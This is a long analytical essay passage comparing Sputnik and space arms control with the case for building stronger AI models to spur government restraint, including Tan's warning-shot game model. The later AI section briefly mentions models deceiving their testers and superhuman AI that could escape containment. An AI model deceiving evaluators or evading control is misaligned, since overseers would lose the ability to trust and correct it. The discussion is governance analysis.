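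It isn't clear that Sputnik 1 was a demonstration aimed at a chosen audience. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, and his team built it in a month to beat the Americans, but Khrushchev had expected "just another Korolev rocket launch". The outcry in the American press then convinced the Soviets to go ahead with Sputnik 2, according to Scientific American's *Sputnik Hype Launched One-Sided Space Race*. Sputnik 2, which carried a dog into orbit on November 3, was a demonstration, because by then Soviet leaders knew whom a launch would impress.

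### From calm to new agencies

Eisenhower first took reporters' questions about Sputnik on October 9. He tried to reassure them, saying that the satellite did not raise his apprehensions "one iota". He had good reasons to be calm, some of which he could not share. American U-2 spy planes had photographed parts of the Soviet Union since 1956, and the government was secretly developing spy satellites. He also thought that competing over feats in space would waste money.

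The furor took several days to build, according to *One Small Ball in the Air*, while opinion-makers worked out what the launch meant for national security. George Reedy, an aide to Senator Lyndon Johnson, advised that the issue could "blast the Republicans out of the water" if Democrats handled it properly. Johnson opened hearings on military preparedness in late November, and for weeks the newspapers reported officials' and scientists' testimony about American weakness.

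On November 7 a panel of outside experts gave Eisenhower a secret study known as the Gaither report, after the panel's first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither. Eisenhower had asked for a study of fallout shelters that spring, before Sputnik, but the panel went well beyond shelters. It warned that Soviet missiles might soon be able to destroy American bombers on the ground, and it recommended about $44 billion in extra spending over five years, more than half of it for shelters. The defense budget was then roughly $40 billion a year. Paul Nitze, who had opposed postponing the Mike test in 1952, wrote much of the report. Eisenhower rejected most of the panel's advice, but *The Washington Post* published the report's main points on December 20.

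By then the first attempt at an American satellite had failed. Engineers had planned the December launch of Vanguard as a test of the rocket, but after Sputnik the White House treated it as the American reply and refused another delay, although scientists warned of technical problems. On December 6 the rocket rose a few feet and exploded in front of the press, which called it "Flopnik" and "Kaputnik". Stimson had feared a dud like this when he considered demonstrating the atomic bomb. The humiliation was brief. On January 31, 1958, the army put the satellite Explorer 1 into orbit with the type of rocket that Eisenhower had passed over.

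Eisenhower asked Congress for an extra $1.3 billion for defense to speed up the missile programs. He admitted that two-thirds of it was "more to stabilize public opinion than to meet the real need". He had wanted to leave space to the Pentagon because he thought its officials would be less tempted by expensive stunts, but he came to support a civilian agency, the National Aeronautics and Space Administration (NASA). Both he and NASA's first administrator later said that the agency was based on "psychological values".

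| Program | Before Sputnik | After Sputnik |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long-range missiles | High priority since the mid-1950s; first launch of the Atlas missile in June 1957 | Part of the extra $1.3 billion for defense |
| First satellite | Vanguard, planned for 1958 | A rushed launch, with the army's Explorer as a backup |
| Spy satellites | In secret development | A faster CIA program, Corona, from February 1958 |
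| Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), for military research | None | Opened in February 1958 with about $520 million |
| Civilian space agency | A small aeronautics research agency | NASA, opened on October 1, 1958; about $330 million in its first year |
| Federal aid for science and language teaching | Proposals that had stalled in Congress | National Defense Education Act, September 1958; about $1 billion over four years |
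| Landing people on the Moon | No approved plan | Kennedy's proposal of May 1961 |

Much of this would have happened without Sputnik. The missiles and spy satellites were already well under way, and supporters of federal aid to education had wanted a law for years. Sputnik gave them a national defense argument, which they put in the law's title. ARPA, NASA and the Moon landing owed much more to Sputnik, and it is hard to imagine Congress paying for the landing if the Americans had reached orbit first.

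### Whether the public was alarmed

Officials acted as if the public was close to panic, though the surveys Michael collected suggest a much milder reaction. James Killian, whom Eisenhower made his science adviser that November, described a crisis of confidence spreading "like a windblown forest fire".

Six months before Sputnik's launch, half of Americans had never heard of an earth satellite. In Baltimore, 60% had heard of one but only about 17% had a realistic idea of what it was, and these figures barely changed after Sputnik despite all the articles explaining it. Gallup found that the launch surprised only about half the public. In a sample from Washington and Chicago, half thought Sputnik was a blow to American prestige, and 60% expected the United States to make the next great advance. The Opinion Research Corporation found that 13% of respondents thought the country had fallen dangerously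 behind, 36% thought it was behind but would catch up, and 46% thought it was at least level. In Minnesota, 65% believed the United States could launch its own satellite within 30 days, but it took almost four months.

Michael concluded that any trauma Sputnik caused was in Washington. The *New York Times* gave the launch a three-row headline, while the *Milwaukee Sentinel* ran a short article on page three, and he thought most Americans' reactions were closer to the Milwaukee paper's. Politicians judged public feeling by the amount of news coverage, and their own alarmed statements then produced more coverage.

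Several of these polls were local, and a calm answer to an interviewer may hide some worry. The political analyst Samuel Lubell found no panic in the weeks after the launch, but he thought people in New Jersey had misgivings despite appearing unconcerned. About half of the Opinion Research sample thought the country was behind. Still, it seems fairly clear that the alarm began with politicians, officials and the press, and that most of the public never fully shared it. As in the surveys about the Bikini tests, people could accept an unwelcome fact without being very worried about it.

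Opinion abroad moved more. Less than two weeks after the launch, the United States Information Agency's *World Opinion and the Soviet Satellite* (1957) described a severe blow to American prestige and concern among allies about the military balance. Barnhart reports that in 1960, 59% of the French expected the Soviet Union to lead the world in science by 1970, while 18% expected the United States to. French support for neutrality in the Cold War had risen from 39% to 57% in the year after Sputnik, though the collapse of the French government in May 1958 and Charles de Gaulle's return to power could explain some of that increase. The damage faded in some places, such as Latin America, where the United States had regained most of its lost prestige according to a 1959 review of foreign opinion on NASA's website.

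### Competing to look strongest

In what Barnhart calls a prestige race, countries choose projects that will impress other people, even if the projects have little military use, whereas in an ordinary arms race they build whatever best protects them from a rival's new weapons. She expects a prestige race when a country close behind the leader achieves something spectacular in a field on which the leader's reputation depends. The leader is usually content with things as they are and reluctant to compete, but may overspend once its position seems in danger.

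In his second term, Eisenhower first proposed competing with the Soviet Union where the United States was already ahead, such as in industry and trade. He then tried to interest the public in useful satellites, including one that broadcast his recorded Christmas greeting in 1958. By the 1960 election the United States had launched more and better satellites than the Soviets, but the Soviets had bigger rockets and had achieved the famous firsts. Early that year Eisenhower approved a policy paper with a warning against letting the world think the United States was "second best".

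John F. Kennedy campaigned on the loss of American prestige. On May 25, 1961, six weeks after Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space, Kennedy asked Congress to pay for a landing on the Moon. His defense secretary, Robert McNamara, had advised him that major achievements in space brought prestige even when their scientific, commercial or military value was marginal. In a private meeting in 1962, Kennedy told the head of NASA that beating the Soviets was the only justification for spending so much, "because I am not that interested in space." At its peak, the Apollo program took more than 4% of the federal budget.

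That is strong evidence for Barnhart's theory, at least about Apollo. Prestige explains less about the missile programs, since many officials feared a Soviet attack and Eisenhower thought a third of his extra money met a real need. Her article also leaves out Soviet motives.

Barnhart suggests that prestige races might be a fairly peaceful substitute for more dangerous competition, but she leaves the question open. The United States built hundreds of missiles during the Apollo years, so Apollo did not replace the arms race. Her theory also points to a problem for the demonstration argument. Someone who displays a dangerous technology wants the audience to think about the danger, but the audience may care more about having come second. If so, a country can respond with an achievement of its own without reducing the danger.

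### The missile gap

Sputnik made the Soviet missile force look far stronger than it was, unlike the 1946 Able shot at Bikini, which had led people to underestimate the atomic bomb. The launch showed that the Soviets had a powerful rocket, and many Americans concluded that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of missiles. The fear that it was far ahead, or soon would be, became known as the "missile gap".

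| Estimate | Soviet long-range missiles |
| --- | --- |
| American intelligence, August 1958 | Possibly 500 in 1961 or 1962 |
| The newspaper columnist Joseph Alsop, 1958 | 1,000 in 1961 |
| American intelligence, February 1960 | 140 to 200 on launchers by mid-1961 |
| American intelligence, September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers |
| Actual force at the main operational base, 1961 | 4 launchers |

The rocket that launched Sputnik was a poor weapon. It needed an enormous launch pad and hours of preparation, and crews could not keep it fueled and ready for long. Soviet leaders therefore deployed only a few and waited for better designs. American analysts had little information about deployment, so their early estimates were mostly of how many missiles Soviet factories could produce if they built them as fast as possible. Khrushchev encouraged overestimates by boasting in November 1959 that one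 factory had made 250 missiles with hydrogen warheads in a year.

Eisenhower doubted that there was a missile gap, partly because of the U-2 photographs, but he could not publish them without revealing the flights. Kennedy and other Democrats used the issue against the Republicans in 1960. The first successful Corona satellite, in August 1960, photographed more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined, and later ones showed how few missiles the Soviets had. McNamara told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap in the Soviets' favor. That October, Roswell Gilpatric made American superiority public in the speech he gave after Khrushchev announced the 50-megaton bomb.

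The mistake continued to have effects after it was corrected. The Kennedy administration built 1,000 Minuteman missiles, probably more than it would have without three years of warnings about a missile gap, though military pressure and plans from before 1961 also contributed. The exposure of Khrushchev's bluff may have been one of his reasons for sending missiles to Cuba in 1962.

The missile gap is a problem for premise 1 of the demonstration argument, that a display gives its audience a more accurate picture of the danger than words do. Sputnik was a genuine display, but people who had ignored a true announcement in August drew a false conclusion from the launch. They needed to know how many missiles the Soviets were building, and no single launch could show that.

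### Satellites over other countries

Sputnik did contribute to restraint, though few people noticed at the time. Under international law a country controls the air above its territory, but in 1957 nobody had settled whether that control extended into space. If it did, American spy satellites would violate Soviet territory whenever they passed over it. One purpose of the American Vanguard program was to establish a right to fly over other countries with a harmless scientific satellite before sending spy satellites.

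The Soviets flew Sputnik over the United States and many other countries without asking permission, and no government protested. Within days, Donald Quarles, the deputy secretary of defense, told Eisenhower that the Soviets had unintentionally done the United States a good turn by setting a precedent for flying satellites over other countries. In 1962 the Soviets proposed banning the use of satellites for spying, but they dropped the demand the next year, by which time they had spy satellites of their own.

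The right to fly satellites over other countries made later arms control much easier. Negotiations in 1946 had broken down largely because the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in. Satellites made it possible to count missile silos without anyone's consent, and the first agreements to limit American and Soviet missiles, in 1972, relied on satellites for verification. A harmless display had therefore helped, without anyone planning it, to solve the inspection problem that Baruch could not.

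Sputnik's connection to the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 is looser. Sputnik put space on the diplomatic agenda. In January 1958 Eisenhower proposed to the Soviet premier that both countries use space only for peaceful purposes, and that December the UN General Assembly set up a committee on the subject. But the treaty did not open for signature until January 27, 1967, eight years later, and other events in between mattered more. In July 1962 Starfish Prime, an American nuclear explosion about 250 miles up, damaged several satellites. Relations improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and in October 1963, two months after the partial test ban, the General Assembly called on all countries to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union had already said they had no plans to put them there.

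The treaty turned that resolution into law. It bans nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction from orbit, makes space free for all countries to use and forbids anyone to claim the Moon. The freedom to use space comes partly from the precedent that Sputnik set. The ban on nuclear weapons was fairly easy to accept because neither side much wanted them in orbit. A bomb there would have been more expensive and less accurate than a ground-based missile, and nobody had deployed one. Fermi and Rabi had recommended a similar agreement for the hydrogen bomb, to give up the weapon before anyone had it.

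The treaty does not ban other kinds of weapons in orbit, as the Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Acknowledges Space Weapons* (2026) points out. It also does not ban shooting at satellites from the ground.

### Shooting down satellites

The Soviet Union first tested an anti-satellite weapon in 1968. By 2022 there had been 16 destructive tests, which created more than 6,300 pieces of debris, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Commits to ASAT Ban* (2022). The debris moves so fast that even a piece a centimeter across can wreck a satellite, and pieces in higher orbits can stay up for decades.

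On January 11, 2007, China destroyed one of its old weather satellites with a missile at an altitude of 537 miles. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* reports more than 3,500 trackable pieces of debris. China did not announce the test beforehand and took almost two weeks to confirm it. Other countries now knew that China could destroy satellites, but they did not agree on any restraint. In February 2008 Russia and China proposed a treaty against weapons in space, which would not have covered missiles fired from the ground, like the one China had tested. The United States opposed the treaty, and later that month it shot down one of its own failed satellites, officially to keep the satellite's toxic fuel from reaching the ground. That satellite was much lower, and the explosion produced only about 175 trackable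 pieces. India destroyed a satellite in 2019.

On November 15, 2021, Russia hit a defunct Soviet satellite and created more than 1,500 trackable pieces of debris. Seven people on the International Space Station, two of them Russian, had to shelter in their spacecraft. The Russian government said the debris was no threat.

Five months later, on April 18, 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer conduct destructive tests of missiles fired at satellites from the ground, sea or air, and invited other countries to make the same promise. According to the Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*, the Pentagon strongly supported the pledge because debris from such tests could destroy satellites it depends on. On December 7 the UN General Assembly endorsed the idea by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions. China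 and Russia voted against it, and India abstained, as SpaceNews (2023) reported.

The pledge has much in common with the 1963 test ban. In both cases, tests did visible harm to bystanders, other countries could tell who was responsible without inspections, and the promise dealt with the harm while letting everyone keep the weapon. The pledge also required little of the United States, which had already shown in 2008 that it could hit a satellite. The Federation of American Scientists argues that countries don't need destructive tests to know that anti-satellite weapons work, because satellites follow predictable paths and missile defense tests are harder.

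Fewer countries have pledged not to conduct such tests than voted for the resolution. In 2024, the United States told the UN committee on outer space that 38 countries had made the pledge. Of the four countries that have destroyed satellites this way, only the United States has done so. China and Russia object that the pledge is too narrow and want a treaty banning weapons in orbit, which the United States rejects. The Lowy Institute's *Golden Dome* suggests that each side offers binding rules only where it would give up little that it values.

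No country seems to have destroyed a satellite with a missile since November 2021. That may be because of the pledge, or because the countries able to do so had already proved it and now have more of their own satellites to protect. The Secure World Foundation's *2026 Global Counterspace Capabilities Report* (2026) counts 6,904 cataloged pieces of debris from all such tests, of which 2,773 were still in orbit.

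Support for the norm has weakened in Washington. Congress never wrote the pledge into law, so any president can drop it. In July 2026 the American delegate to a UN working group offered seven proposals for responsible behavior in space and did not include the pledge. He dismissed bans on particular technologies as unworkable.

The competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. On September 14, 2026, Troy Meink, the secretary of the Air Force, said for the first time that the United States had weapons in orbit. He gave no details about what they could do, so this was a disclosure rather than a demonstration. China warned of an arms race. In late October a Chinese satellite called Shiyan-33 fired a projectile at a missile launched from Earth, according to anonymous sources cited in *China fired satellite weapon at missile in unprecedented space test, sources say* (2026), a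 Reuters report carried by The Straits Times. Reuters could not determine whether the projectile hit its target. Admiral Samuel Paparo said on December 5 that China had tried to conceal the test, according to Arete News' *U.S. and Chinese space weapons tests raise arms control stakes* (2026).

The United States is working on similar weapons for Golden Dome, a missile defense system that would put hundreds or thousands of interceptors in orbit. The Pentagon expects it to cost about $185 billion over the first ten years, and the Space Force hopes to hold a first test in 2028. A Pentagon official described the Chinese test as a sign that China was developing weapons that threatened American interests (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *Pentagon "Aware" Of Chinese Space-Based Weapon Test*). Asked about the test on December 1, President Trump said, "We test weapons in space," and added that the United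 States was leading.

The Chinese test reportedly left no debris that would endanger other spacecraft. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed extending the pledge to every test that creates debris, including tests of weapons already in orbit. Even that broader pledge would allow a country to test an interceptor in space if it cleaned up the debris or the interceptor missed its target.

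## The argument for building stronger AI models to make governments act

Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and later left to start Safe Superintelligence, which planned to work on superhuman AI without selling weaker products first. In November 2025 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he was having second thoughts about that plan. He thought people, including most who work on AI, could not imagine future AI because it was too different from today's, so "you've got to be showing the thing." He thought reading an essay about what AI will do could not compare with watching an AI do it. He predicted that as AI became more visibly powerful, governments and the public would want to do something.

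Oppenheimer gave a similar reason for finishing the bomb in 1945. In the same five premises, the AI version of the demonstration argument is:

1. Written warnings about AI have not moved leaders, and seeing more capable models will.
2. Leaders who are moved will agree on joint restraint and not race for better models.
3. Whatever a stronger model does to speed up rivals costs less than the political response is worth.
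4. Tests of existing models, forecasts and briefings would not be enough.
5. The company that builds the model controls who sees it, when they see it and what proposal comes with it.

Sutskever argued for premise 1. His prediction that governments would want to do something is vaguer than premise 2, because a government might respond by building its own AI faster. He also expected competing companies to cooperate more on safety, and said it would be nice to have some kind of agreement to restrain the most powerful systems.

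### Building, releasing and staging a display

People often confuse three proposals. A company could build a more capable model so that leaders see the danger, it could release a model it already has, or somebody could stage a controlled display of one danger. Only building creates a new capability. A release spreads an existing one to everybody, including rivals, while a staged display might need only a laptop and a room of officials.

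Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, has come closest to arguing for building stronger models to make governments act. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 8, 2023) gives four reasons for doing safety research on frontier models. Some dangers might appear only in systems close to human level. Some safety methods work only on large models. Researchers also need to know how those methods change as models grow. Finally, if future large models turn out to be very dangerous, somebody has to produce "compelling evidence" of it, and Anthropic expected that this would require using large models.

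That evidence was meant for governments, among others. Anthropic described scenarios from one in which existing safety methods are nearly sufficient to one in which nobody can make very advanced AI safe. In the worst case, it wrote, its role would be to "sound the alarm" so that the world's institutions could work to prevent dangerous AI. Warning the world was therefore the last of four stated motives for building large models, and it depended on how the research turned out.

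Anthropic was much more cautious about showing what it had built. It generally did not publish research on making models more capable, and said it wanted to be thoughtful about even demonstrating frontier capabilities. It trained the first version of its model Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude only after the gap between Claude and publicly available models had narrowed.

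Accounts of why researchers made language models so large mostly give motives other than alarming governments, such as research goals. In 2019 several future founders of Anthropic, then at OpenAI, worked out "scaling laws", which predict how much a model improves with more data and computing power. Anthropic writes that these results partly justified training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020. Dario Amodei, who helped lead that work and now runs Anthropic, said in 2019 that he wanted a language model strong enough to have a meaningful conversation about human values, so that people could give it feedback.

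OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February 2023, argued for deploying successively more powerful systems on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as AI that is generally smarter than humans. It said a gradual transition would give people and policymakers time to understand what was happening, experience the benefits and drawbacks, and "put regulation in place". OpenAI also wanted to deploy its models to learn from how people used them, and because it thought more use of AI would do good.

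OpenAI repeated the argument two years later in *How we think about safety and alignment*, where it contrasted gradual release with its caution over GPT-2, a much weaker model that it had at first declined to release in 2019. Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, objected that this misrepresented the history. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared what it learned at each one, which was entirely consistent with gradual release (Fortune, 2025). Policymakers get more time to understand a model if a company is willing to pause between steps, so it matters whether OpenAI's version of gradual release allows for such pauses.

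OpenAI now supports restraint in principle. In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki (2026), in *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's plan for its next phase, called for an international organization that could help the world slow frontier development when needed. They also planned to build an automated AI researcher, and thought AI systems might be doing a significant fraction of the company's research by March 2028. They justified the automated researcher as a way to speed up science and work on AI safety, but didn't suggest that it would help create the international organization.

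The proposal for a staged display is the closest to what Franck's committee wanted. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that if the safety problem proved insoluble, better ways of identifying unsafe models would make it possible to demonstrate this convincingly to others. In online forums, some people worried about AI have suggested a controlled demonstration of its destructive potential, which they hope would draw as much attention as Hiroshima without the deaths. Whether this requires a stronger model depends on the danger. If an existing model can deceive its testers or help a criminal, someone can show that to a minister today. If the danger will appear only in later models, a display today would have to be partly make-believe, so a skeptical official could dismiss it.

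### Whether seeing AI changes minds

Verbal warnings about AI do seem to have trouble persuading policymakers. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has written that people who think AI could literally end the world often don't realize how "completely crazy" they sound to a senior policymaker, who may already be dealing with a land war in Europe and a trading system in upheaval. But this could be as much a problem with the message or its timing as with words in general, since a minister too busy to read about AI may also be too busy to watch a demonstration of it.

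Some people have also changed their minds after seeing a model. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had been thinking about AI for a decade or so, but that GPT-3 made him expect the great change within his lifetime, and perhaps within the decade. This shows that a demonstration can persuade someone who already knows what to look for, but most officials don't have that knowledge.

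ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is a better example because so many people tried it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had worked at OpenAI, thought it had such an impact because there was a big gap between what people believed language models could do and what they could do. The underlying technology was not new and anyone could have read about it, so the release probably corrected a false belief that articles had not.

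But people disagreed about what the release meant. OpenAI called it a "Rorschach test" for experts. Those who expected AI to advance in small steps saw a chance to learn, while those who expected a sudden leap saw a setback for safety. The effect of a release may also wear off as models improve. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* described the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do as "immense", even though anyone had been able to try ChatGPT for three years. A person who uses a model to fix the grammar in emails learns little about whether it can find flaws in a bank's software, so releasing a product may be a poor way to show people its most dangerous abilities.

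Most of this evidence is anecdotal, and Sutskever called his own view a prediction. A proper test would randomly assign officials either to read about a capability or to watch a model use it, then ask them how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would accept limits on their own country's companies. The second question matters more because the 1946 surveys found that people could grasp the atomic bomb's power and still oppose UN control of it. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI presented such an experiment to support the case for demonstrating AI, and without one it is hard to say how much a demonstration adds to a good briefing.

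### How much a display speeds up the race

The most obvious objection is that a company defeats the purpose of warning about an AI race if it speeds up that race by building stronger models. OpenAI partly conceded this in 2023, when it listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible harms of deployment and said it would change its plans if the harms outweighed the benefits.

Christiano and Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, tried to estimate the effect in January 2023, in the comments on Christiano's post *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's judgments of its answers. Christiano helped develop it, and OpenAI used it for ChatGPT.) Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of extra investment, by setting off a contest between Google and Microsoft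 and raising OpenAI's value. Christiano at first found this unreasonable. Habryka turned out to be counting total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%, and Christiano was then probably happy to agree.

They still differed on how much sooner AGI would arrive as a result. Christiano thought the release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. Habryka put it closer to eight to 16 weeks, because he expected the new money to go more directly into AGI than most AI investment does, and because he saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race a great deal. Both said they were guessing. Even Habryka's figure is much smaller than the year or two of lead that the United States plausibly lost by bombing Hiroshima, though that figure concerns the timing of a rival's program, while his concerns the arrival of the technology itself.

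Christiano's main reason for a low estimate was that people would soon have discovered what language models could do anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT. This is a fair reply to the charge that the ChatGPT release sped up the race, but it weakens the case for the release as a warning by about as much. If the public was going to find out by March anyway, the November release gave governments at most four extra months of warning. A company can't consistently claim that its demonstration made little difference to rivals because they would soon have learned the same thing, and also that governments would have remained unaware without it.

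Habryka was more worried about the number of competitors than about a difference of weeks. He thought regulation would be much harder in a world where both Google and Microsoft were putting everything into AI. Another commenter replied that large companies often like rules that burden smaller rivals, and that a series of startling products might make ordinary people more willing to support regulation. A display could make restraint more popular and politicians readier to listen, while also making restraint harder to achieve by putting more money and lobbying behind development.

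Builders often argue that someone else will build the technology if they don't. Amodei told a reporter for TIME's *Inside Anthropic* that AI is made from simple components, and that anyone with enough money can build it. Robert Wilson said much the same about the bomb. This argument is a reason to think that one company would achieve little by abstaining, but it doesn't show that the company will persuade governments of anything by taking part.

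### Warning and selling

The scientists at Los Alamos in 1945 weren't selling bombs, but an AI company that releases a powerful model to help society adjust also earns money from it, and an outsider usually can't tell which purpose led to the release. Safety research also serves both purposes, because businesses want models that follow instructions and don't make things up. A Fortune profile of Anthropic put a passage on the company's research under the heading "Safety leads to sales". Some skeptics even suspect that companies talk about danger to make their products sound powerful.

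A company's warning can be true even if its motives are mixed. A company that says its own product might be catastrophic gives regulators a reason to restrict it, which most industries avoid doing. Anthropic also gave up some commercial advantage when it held Claude back in 2022. But when a company warns about a technology while raising billions of dollars to build it, officials have reason to wonder how seriously the company takes its own warning. That makes the company a less credible messenger than an independent scientist with the same evidence.

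A company's sincerity could be judged by things it would do only if it wanted to warn people, such as showing a new model to officials before it had a product to sell, publishing its model's worst failures in detail, or saying in advance what result would make it stop. The plan to warn the world with the bomb had no such stopping rule, but AI companies have at least discussed one. In 2023 Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if it could meet safety standards, and OpenAI wanted public standards for when a company should stop training a model. A stopping rule is good evidence of sincerity only if the company must follow it even when it has a lot to lose by stopping.

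### Testing and forecasting as cheaper evidence

Premise 4 is probably easier to dispute for AI than for the bomb, because companies have already built and released very capable models. Independent testers can study these models without building stronger ones, and forecasters can project future capabilities from current trends.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), finds that decision-makers have historically underused forecasts. One reason is that an official who learns that an event has a 20% chance of happening still knows little about whether a particular decision would change that chance. Forecasts of AGI also disagree widely, partly because people define AGI differently. Experts with similar training reach very different conclusions from the same data, so an official who would rather do nothing can find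 a forecast to justify it.

RAND recommends better forecasts and tests rather than a bigger demonstration. Forecasters should say how the outlook changes under different policies. Governments should decide in advance which observable events would make them revise their plans, such as an AI system completing a several-week software project by itself, or AI systems doing more than half of AI research. Sarma and colleagues want organizations outside the AI companies to do more of the testing, with new questions, because the leading benchmarks often become too easy within two years. An event that a government has chosen in advance may persuade officials more than a company's demonstration, because they have already agreed on what it would mean.

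A supporter of building stronger models could answer that tests of today's models can't reveal a danger that exists only in future ones. Anthropic made this point in 2023, writing that the worst scenarios might look like the best ones until very powerful AI exists. That is a serious problem for testing, but it is at least as serious for the demonstration argument. If the convincing evidence appears only when the dangerous system does, a company that builds the system to get the evidence has already created the danger. Los Alamos could limit the damage from a test bomb by exploding it in a desert, but it is less clear that anyone could contain a superhuman AI while officials examined it.

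The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley that expects superhuman AI to cause human extinction by default, objects to this approach. OpenAI had said it would learn from deployment as well as theory. MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* replies that this treats what companies learn by building as the only meaningful evidence. It argues that if there is a decent chance of extinction, the sensible response to uncertainty is to wait. This is less persuasive to people who doubt that theory and small experiments can settle anything, as many researchers in the field do.

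### A model in which a warning shot changes nothing

Some people who oppose deliberate demonstrations still hope that a warning shot will frighten governments into cooperating. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2026, revised from a December 2025 version), Tan argues that a warning shot alone will not slow the race. His argument is mathematical and applies equally to a deliberate demonstration.

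Tan, a finance researcher, imagines two countries racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the AGI is safe and worth V, of which the leader keeps most and the follower gets a share S. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each country D, whichever of them caused it. The leader's expected payoff is

(1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

and the follower's is

SπV − (1 − π)D.

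A country wants to go first if the leader's payoff is larger. The term (1 − π)D appears in both, so it disappears when one is subtracted from the other, and what remains is

(1 − 2S)πV − I.

If this is positive, each country wants to deploy before the other, however bad the catastrophe would be. Tan calls this the cancellation effect.

Suppose that AGI is worth 25, deploying it costs 10, it has an 80% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything, so that S is zero. Leaders believe at first that a catastrophe would cost each country 40. Then a warning shot convinces them that it would cost 100. (The numbers are invented, but the first three rows follow Tan's formulas.)

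| Expected payoff | Before the warning shot (D = 40) | After it (D = 100) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deploying first | 2 | −10 |
| Letting the rival deploy first | −8 | −20 |
| Advantage of going first | 10 | 10 |
| Neither country deploys | 0 | 0 |

After the warning shot, a country expects to lose 10 by deploying but deploys anyway, because it expects to lose 20 if its rival deploys. Tan calls the conditions under which this happens the "suicide region". The region grows as D rises, because a larger D lowers the expected payoff from deploying but doesn't reduce its advantage over coming second.

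A country that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's has even more reason to hurry. If it thinks the rival's AGI would have only a 70% chance of being safe, going first is worth 14 before the warning shot and 20 after it. Tan calls the extra amount a "saviour premium". In this version of the argument, the people most frightened by the warning shot race the hardest if they also think they are more careful than their rivals.

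### Which assumptions the result depends on

Tan leaves the last row of the table, "neither deploys", out of his comparison because he assumes that the race is under way and that the rival will deploy if a country waits. Suppose instead that a country thinks there is a chance r that its rival will deploy. Its expected loss from waiting is then r times the loss from the rival's AGI. Before the warning shot, the country should deploy whatever r is, because it gains 2 even if the rival would have held back. Afterward, it should deploy only if r is above 50%. The warning shot therefore turns a situation in which restraint was never worthwhile into one in which each country would prefer to hold back if it could trust the other to do the same.

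An earlier RAND model by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon reaches a similar conclusion. As Tan describes it, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of moving first. He replies that they model the choice before the race begins, whereas his own model takes the rival's acceleration as given. He describes the difference fairly, but Kennedy and Khrushchev were also in the middle of a race in October 1962, and after an AI disaster the two sides would be trying to find out whether the other would keep accelerating.

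The effect of the warning shot also depends on whether it changes leaders' beliefs about how bad a catastrophe would be, as Tan assumes, or about how likely one is. The chance of safety, π, doesn't cancel out, because a country wins nothing from an AGI that it can't control. If the warning shot convinces leaders that the chance of a safe AGI is 40% rather than 80%, the advantage of going first in the example falls from 10 to zero, whatever D is. A demonstration that shows leaders they would lose control of their own AI should therefore deter them more than one that shows how powerful AI is. The effect is smaller if deployment costs little compared with the value of the prize, since even a slim chance of winning then justifies deploying.

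The cancellation also requires a country to lose the same amount from a catastrophe whether it leads or follows. An accident that mostly harmed the country that deployed the AI would be a reason not to go first. Tan proposes creating such a difference on purpose by making a developer post a large sum before deployment, which it would lose if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. In the example, an extra loss of 50 for the leader alone removes the advantage of going first after the warning shot. Tan finds that the penalty would have to be 2D to make the leader as cautious as someone who cared about both countries, and he admits that nobody could post that much if D is the loss from global ruin. He thinks smaller penalties would still help with smaller disasters. It isn't obvious, though, who would hold the money between two governments.

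Sharing the benefits of a safe AGI also reduces the incentive to rush, because it makes coming second less bad. If the follower were guaranteed a quarter of the value, the advantage of going first in the example would again be zero, and with an equal split no country would ever gain by rushing. Verification helps in a more limited way. A leader that can see its rival is years behind has time to wait, but a country that sees its rival about to finish may rush to deploy an unsafe system.

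Tan grants that a warning shot could matter if it was severe enough to make governments adopt such measures, and most people who hope for one claim only that. His model is useful mainly because it shows why fear alone might not be enough, as it wasn't in 1946.

An AI disaster might also be hard to interpret. The *Lucky Dragon* incident pointed to one cause, fallout, and a fairly simple remedy. Tan's examples of possible AI warning shots include a trading program that sets off a financial crash, a system that cuts power to hospitals to balance the grid, and criminals who use a freely available model to make a pathogen. Each suggests a different rule, and a government could respond to the first two by regulating banks and power companies without restricting frontier models.

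In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) suggest preparing before anyone is frightened. They want governments to build an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to monitor and stop frontier development everywhere, in case they later decide to use it. They think people who disagree about whether to halt AI could still agree that halting it should be possible. One of the first of the agenda's roughly 400 open questions is how to create a common understanding of the risks, so they don't claim to know what would persuade governments either. But much of the work, such as learning to track the specialized chips that frontier models need, could begin without demonstrating a more powerful model.

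## What governments did after displays of AI capability

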